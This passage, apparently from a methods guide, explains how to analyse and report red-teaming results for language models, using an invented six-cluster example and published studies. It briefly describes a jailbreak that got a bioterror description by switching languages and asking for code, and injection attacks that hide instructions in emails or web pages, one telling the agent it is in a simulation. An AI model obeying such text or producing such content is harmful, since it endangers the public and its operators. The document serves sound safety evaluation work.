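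*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing reasoning from kinds with no examples to kinds with fewer than a chosen minimum, which makes it better suited to thinly covered hazards. If an analyst set the minimum at 300 attempts per cluster, clusters E and F would both fall below it. Together they account for 10.6% of the six clusters' exposure in real use and nearly all of the risk.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

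Some failures are too rare for any practical test to detect reliably. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, while a deployment with ten billion prompts would produce about a hundred such failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from near misses. Most prompts that fail once would succeed occasionally if somebody repeated them often enough. The researchers therefore measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, *p*, which is the chance that a single reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. They turn this into a score:

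score = −ln(−ln *p*)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring at least *s*) ≈ *a* × *s* + *b*

Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 10,000 or 100,000 would reach. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. A line through these two points puts the one-in-10,000 prompt at about 4.6% and the one-in-100,000 prompt at about 13%. A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 prompts would have reason to expect some in 10,000 or 100,000.

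Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on models from 2024, using generated requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any useful answer, because that took little compute to calculate. Their longest forecasts covered a three-order-of-magnitude increase in scale, but the increase from a test to a year of public use could be much larger.

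The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and Schwarzer and Niekum show that it can fail badly when they don't. If real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, the line fits only the other prompts and the forecast is too low. The forecast can also be too low because the top scores curve away from a straight line. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it was too low for all eleven language models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its rare failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, but both used artificial settings: a game about guarding a password and a grid with traps.

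Forecasting doesn't solve the problem of thin coverage. F has fewer than the ten attempts the line needs. An analyst would first have to collect several hundred varied weapons prompts, and the forecast would hold only for similar prompts.

Other researchers try to produce rare failures more efficiently instead of extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws replies from a second model that fails more often, then reweights them to estimate the original model's failure rate on one query. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model but devote more of the sampling to unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This is a fair objection for weapons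 instructions, because somebody then has to store them.

### Where to spend 600 more attempts

Suppose that the budget allows 600 more attempts on the invented system. The table compares three ways to divide them.

| Invented cluster | By past counts | Equally | By severity and uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Insults | 252 | 100 | 10 |
| B. Cheating and petty fraud | 156 | 100 | 10 |
| C. Misinformation | 114 | 100 | 15 |
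| D. Personal data | 70.8 | 100 | 15 |
| E. Encouraging self-harm | 6.72 | 100 | 150 |
| F. Mass-casualty weapons | 0.48 | 100 | 400 |

If an organiser simply runs the exercise for longer, new attempts will be distributed roughly in proportion to past counts. F would get at most one more attempt, while insults would get 252 more, although their success rate is already known to within about one percentage point.

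An equal split would greatly reduce the uncertainty about F. If all 100 new attempts failed, F would have one success in 108, and the upper end of its 95% interval would drop from 53% to about 5%. Its risk could still be as high as 50,000, so we couldn't tell whether it ranks above or below E. If 400 new attempts all failed, the upper end would be about 1.4% and the risk at most 14,000, below E's estimate of 20,000. But if F's true rate is one in eight, about 50 of the 400 would succeed, and F would rank above E even at the low end of its new interval.

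The last column comes from a rule that statisticians use to divide a survey among groups, with some adjustment by hand. To estimate total risk as precisely as possible, the number of attempts for each cluster should be proportional to:

exposure × harm per success × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the cluster's success rate. If no attempts had been made yet, the rule would give F 504 of the 600 attempts, E 91, and the other four clusters five in total. Because the existing attempts already cover the other clusters comparatively well, the rule would now give all 600 to F. That result depends on the invented harm units and on a success rate estimated from eight attempts, so it would be reckless to follow it exactly. The table therefore assigns 150 attempts to E and 50 to checking the other four clusters for changes.

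None of the three columns includes an allocation for hazards outside the six clusters. Asking the same crowd to explore freely would be a poor use of the money, since a Good-Turing estimate of 0.4% implies only two or three new kinds of hazard in 600 attempts. People with different knowledge or different instructions would be more likely to find new ones. More attempts of any sort would not reduce the uncertainty in the exposure figures.

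### Assigned topics, experts and automated search

People who can choose their topics may keep avoiding weapons and self-harm, so someone has to assign those topics. In *STAR*, Weidinger and colleagues used software to write a separate set of instructions for each conversation. Each set specified which rule of a safety policy to break, how aggressively to attack, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also specified a demographic group. The red teamer chose the topic but had to commit to it before starting. The 225 red teamers were paid for their time and produced 8,360 conversations.

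The assignments changed how often testers covered a topic. In the samples that Weidinger and colleagues compared, medical topics accounted for 564 of the 3,976 *STAR* conversations and 139 of the 3,767 from Anthropic's crowd. But the assigned conversations covered almost nothing outside the instructions. Only one was about maths, and none were about images or software. Weidinger and colleagues claim more deliberate control over where testers look, not a wider search.

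The number of possible assignments also grows quickly. Six hazards, three levels of aggression and five uses make 90 combinations, so 600 attempts would give an average of fewer than seven per combination. Weidinger and colleagues warn that the sample has to grow with the number of combinations to give a reliable figure for each.

For F, the red teamers also need to know some chemistry or biology, because a failed attempt is weak evidence if the person making it can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Weidinger and colleagues suspect that specialists may find detailed assignments restrictive, and suggest giving them the instructions as a starting point. Experts are scarce. They also build each attempt on the last, so under Kaur's rule one expert's whole series would count as a single trial. If thirty experts each followed their own route and failed, the result would support a bound of 9.5%.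 Three hundred dependent attempts by one expert wouldn't support any useful bound, though that expert might well find a weakness the thirty missed.

The choice of judges also affects the result. In *STAR*, people judged that a conversation broke the hate speech rule 50% of the time when it targeted their own group, compared with 41% when it targeted another group.

Automated search can fill a large grid more cheaply than people can. Weidinger and colleagues cite work that treats writing varied prompts as a *quality-diversity search*, which divides the possible prompts into cells, for example by topic and style of attack, and keeps the best prompt found so far for each cell. A popular topic can't crowd out a neglected one, because each has its own cells. However, the search only covers the cells in the grid, so it misses any hazard that the designer forgot to include.

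### Rewarding a documented flaw

Organisers can also change what red teamers report by changing what they pay for. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at DEF CON in August 2024 in which 495 people attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The contest paid for *flaw reports*, which had to show that the model fell short of its own documentation. Judges asked whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. Contestants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400.

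Many contestants began with single prompts that got past the safeguards once. The judges introduced a $50 bounty for interesting examples and a $500 bounty for systematic failures. Contestants then submitted so many jailbreaks, which hide the user's intent to get past safeguards, that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. McGregor and colleagues recommend rewarding single examples but setting limits, since contestants can mass-produce them. One contestant who relied on jailbreaks was frustrated when they stopped qualifying for the $50 bounties he had been earning, but he later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

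The winner of the prize for the best single submission describes his entry in a post for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He had noticed that the documentation didn't rule out legal advice, so he asked the model to summarise laws that don't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", and it invented their contents. He first submitted eight prompts, but the judges wanted 20 different ones. With only 20 prompts, his report showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses, and the developers then added a warning about professional advice to the documentation.

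The same rules could work against a rare, severe finding. On the first day, the same contestant earned a bounty by getting the model to describe a bioterror attack. He asked in Japanese, requested the answer as a computer program, and then switched to Korean. On the second day, the organisers required reports in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages, and a single jailbreak no longer earned anything. An exercise that pays only for statistical proof should still screen every such prompt against a watchlist.

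### Keeping nine successes at most

Analysts can also limit repetition after an exercise, when they decide which attempts to keep. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition on attacks that hide instructions in an email, web page or code file for an AI agent to read. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. For a benchmark, the researchers kept at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour, 2,679 in all.

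This cap stops an easy target from filling the benchmark, but one prolific person can still take many places by spreading a template across targets. The largest family of near-identical attacks in the benchmark had 63 members covering 21 scenarios and nine models. All 63 came from one contestant, who told the agent that it was inside a simulation. Each of the next three largest families also came from a single person. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates, so changing one character was enough to avoid removal.

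A cap also can't add examples to an empty cell. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, on only 13 of the 37 behaviours in the main rounds. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is therefore still weighted towards attacks on weaker models.

The benchmark contains only 44 attacks on Opus, 1.6% of the total, but they were unusually informative. They worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. An analyst who started with the largest groups would have reached the most widely effective attacks last, although those attacks would still need a severity rating.

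### What the report should contain

The main table should let a reader see the count, how much of it came from repetition, what the system did, and how bad the result could be, without merging them into one score. For the invented data it might look like this, assuming that no confirmed rating is above the typical level for its cluster:

| Invented cluster | Attempts | Capped count | Success rate, 95% interval | Maximum severity | Rank by count | Rank by capped count | Rank, severity first | Rank by expected harm |
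|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Insults | 4,200 | 1,070 | 9–11% | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| B. Cheating and petty fraud | 2,600 | 2,600 | 28–32% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C. Misinformation | 1,900 | 1,900 | 23–27% | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D. Personal data | 1,180 | 1,180 | 4–6% | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| E. Encouraging self-harm | 112 | 112 | 5–17% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| F. Mass-casualty weapons | 8 | 8 | 0.3–53% | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

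The four rank columns give different orders, and the report should show all four and explain which rule its recommendation follows. It should also note that the interval for A is too narrow, because it was calculated as if thousands of near-identical attempts were independent.

If the team makes the 600 extra attempts, it should report them separately. Adding 400 assigned attempts to F's count would make weapons look like a popular topic. The success rate should also exclude reruns of a prompt that has already worked, because someone chose that prompt for its success.

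Watchlist matches need a list of their own, so that a reader finds them whatever happened to their cluster:

| Watchlist entry | Invented matches that an expert confirmed | Successes | Decision |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | 8 (the filter found 7, a severity rater flagged 1) | 1 | Fix before release; the biosecurity team has 14 days |
| Encouraging self-harm | 112 | 11 | A clinician reads all 11 replies, and the team retests after a fix |

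Last comes a statement of what nobody tested. It should be specific enough for somebody to act on. For the invented exercise it could read:

> No red teamer had training in chemistry or biology. They all wrote in English, and none uploaded a file or gave the system tools. Malicious code is absent from the table because no attempt asked for it. All results apply to one version of the model, with its standard safeguards switched on.

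Gaps like these are common. Weidinger and colleagues report that their red teamers worked only in English and couldn't upload documents. A developer who reads such a statement can decide whether to pay for the missing tests or restrict the use those tests would have covered.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who hasn't seen the raw data can still find most of the weak points by asking for the following:

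- How many people produced each of the three largest clusters, and how does the order change without the busiest two?
- Did anyone write the watchlist, choose the cap or set the severity levels after seeing the counts?
- For every hazard with no successes, how many attempts failed, who made them, and what is the upper bound?
- Who decided that an attempt had failed, and would that person have recognised a correct answer?
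- Where did the algorithm put the attempts that reviewers had flagged as severe?
- When did testing stop, and why then? "The budget ran out" is an acceptable answer. "The failure rate had come down" needs a method like that of Li and colleagues behind it.
- Which exposure figures come from records of real use, and which are guesses?
- How wrong would a guess have to be to change the top two places?
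- Who closed watchlist matches without action, and did they record a reason for each?
- Has the model, its safeguards or its set of tools changed since the red teamers attacked it?
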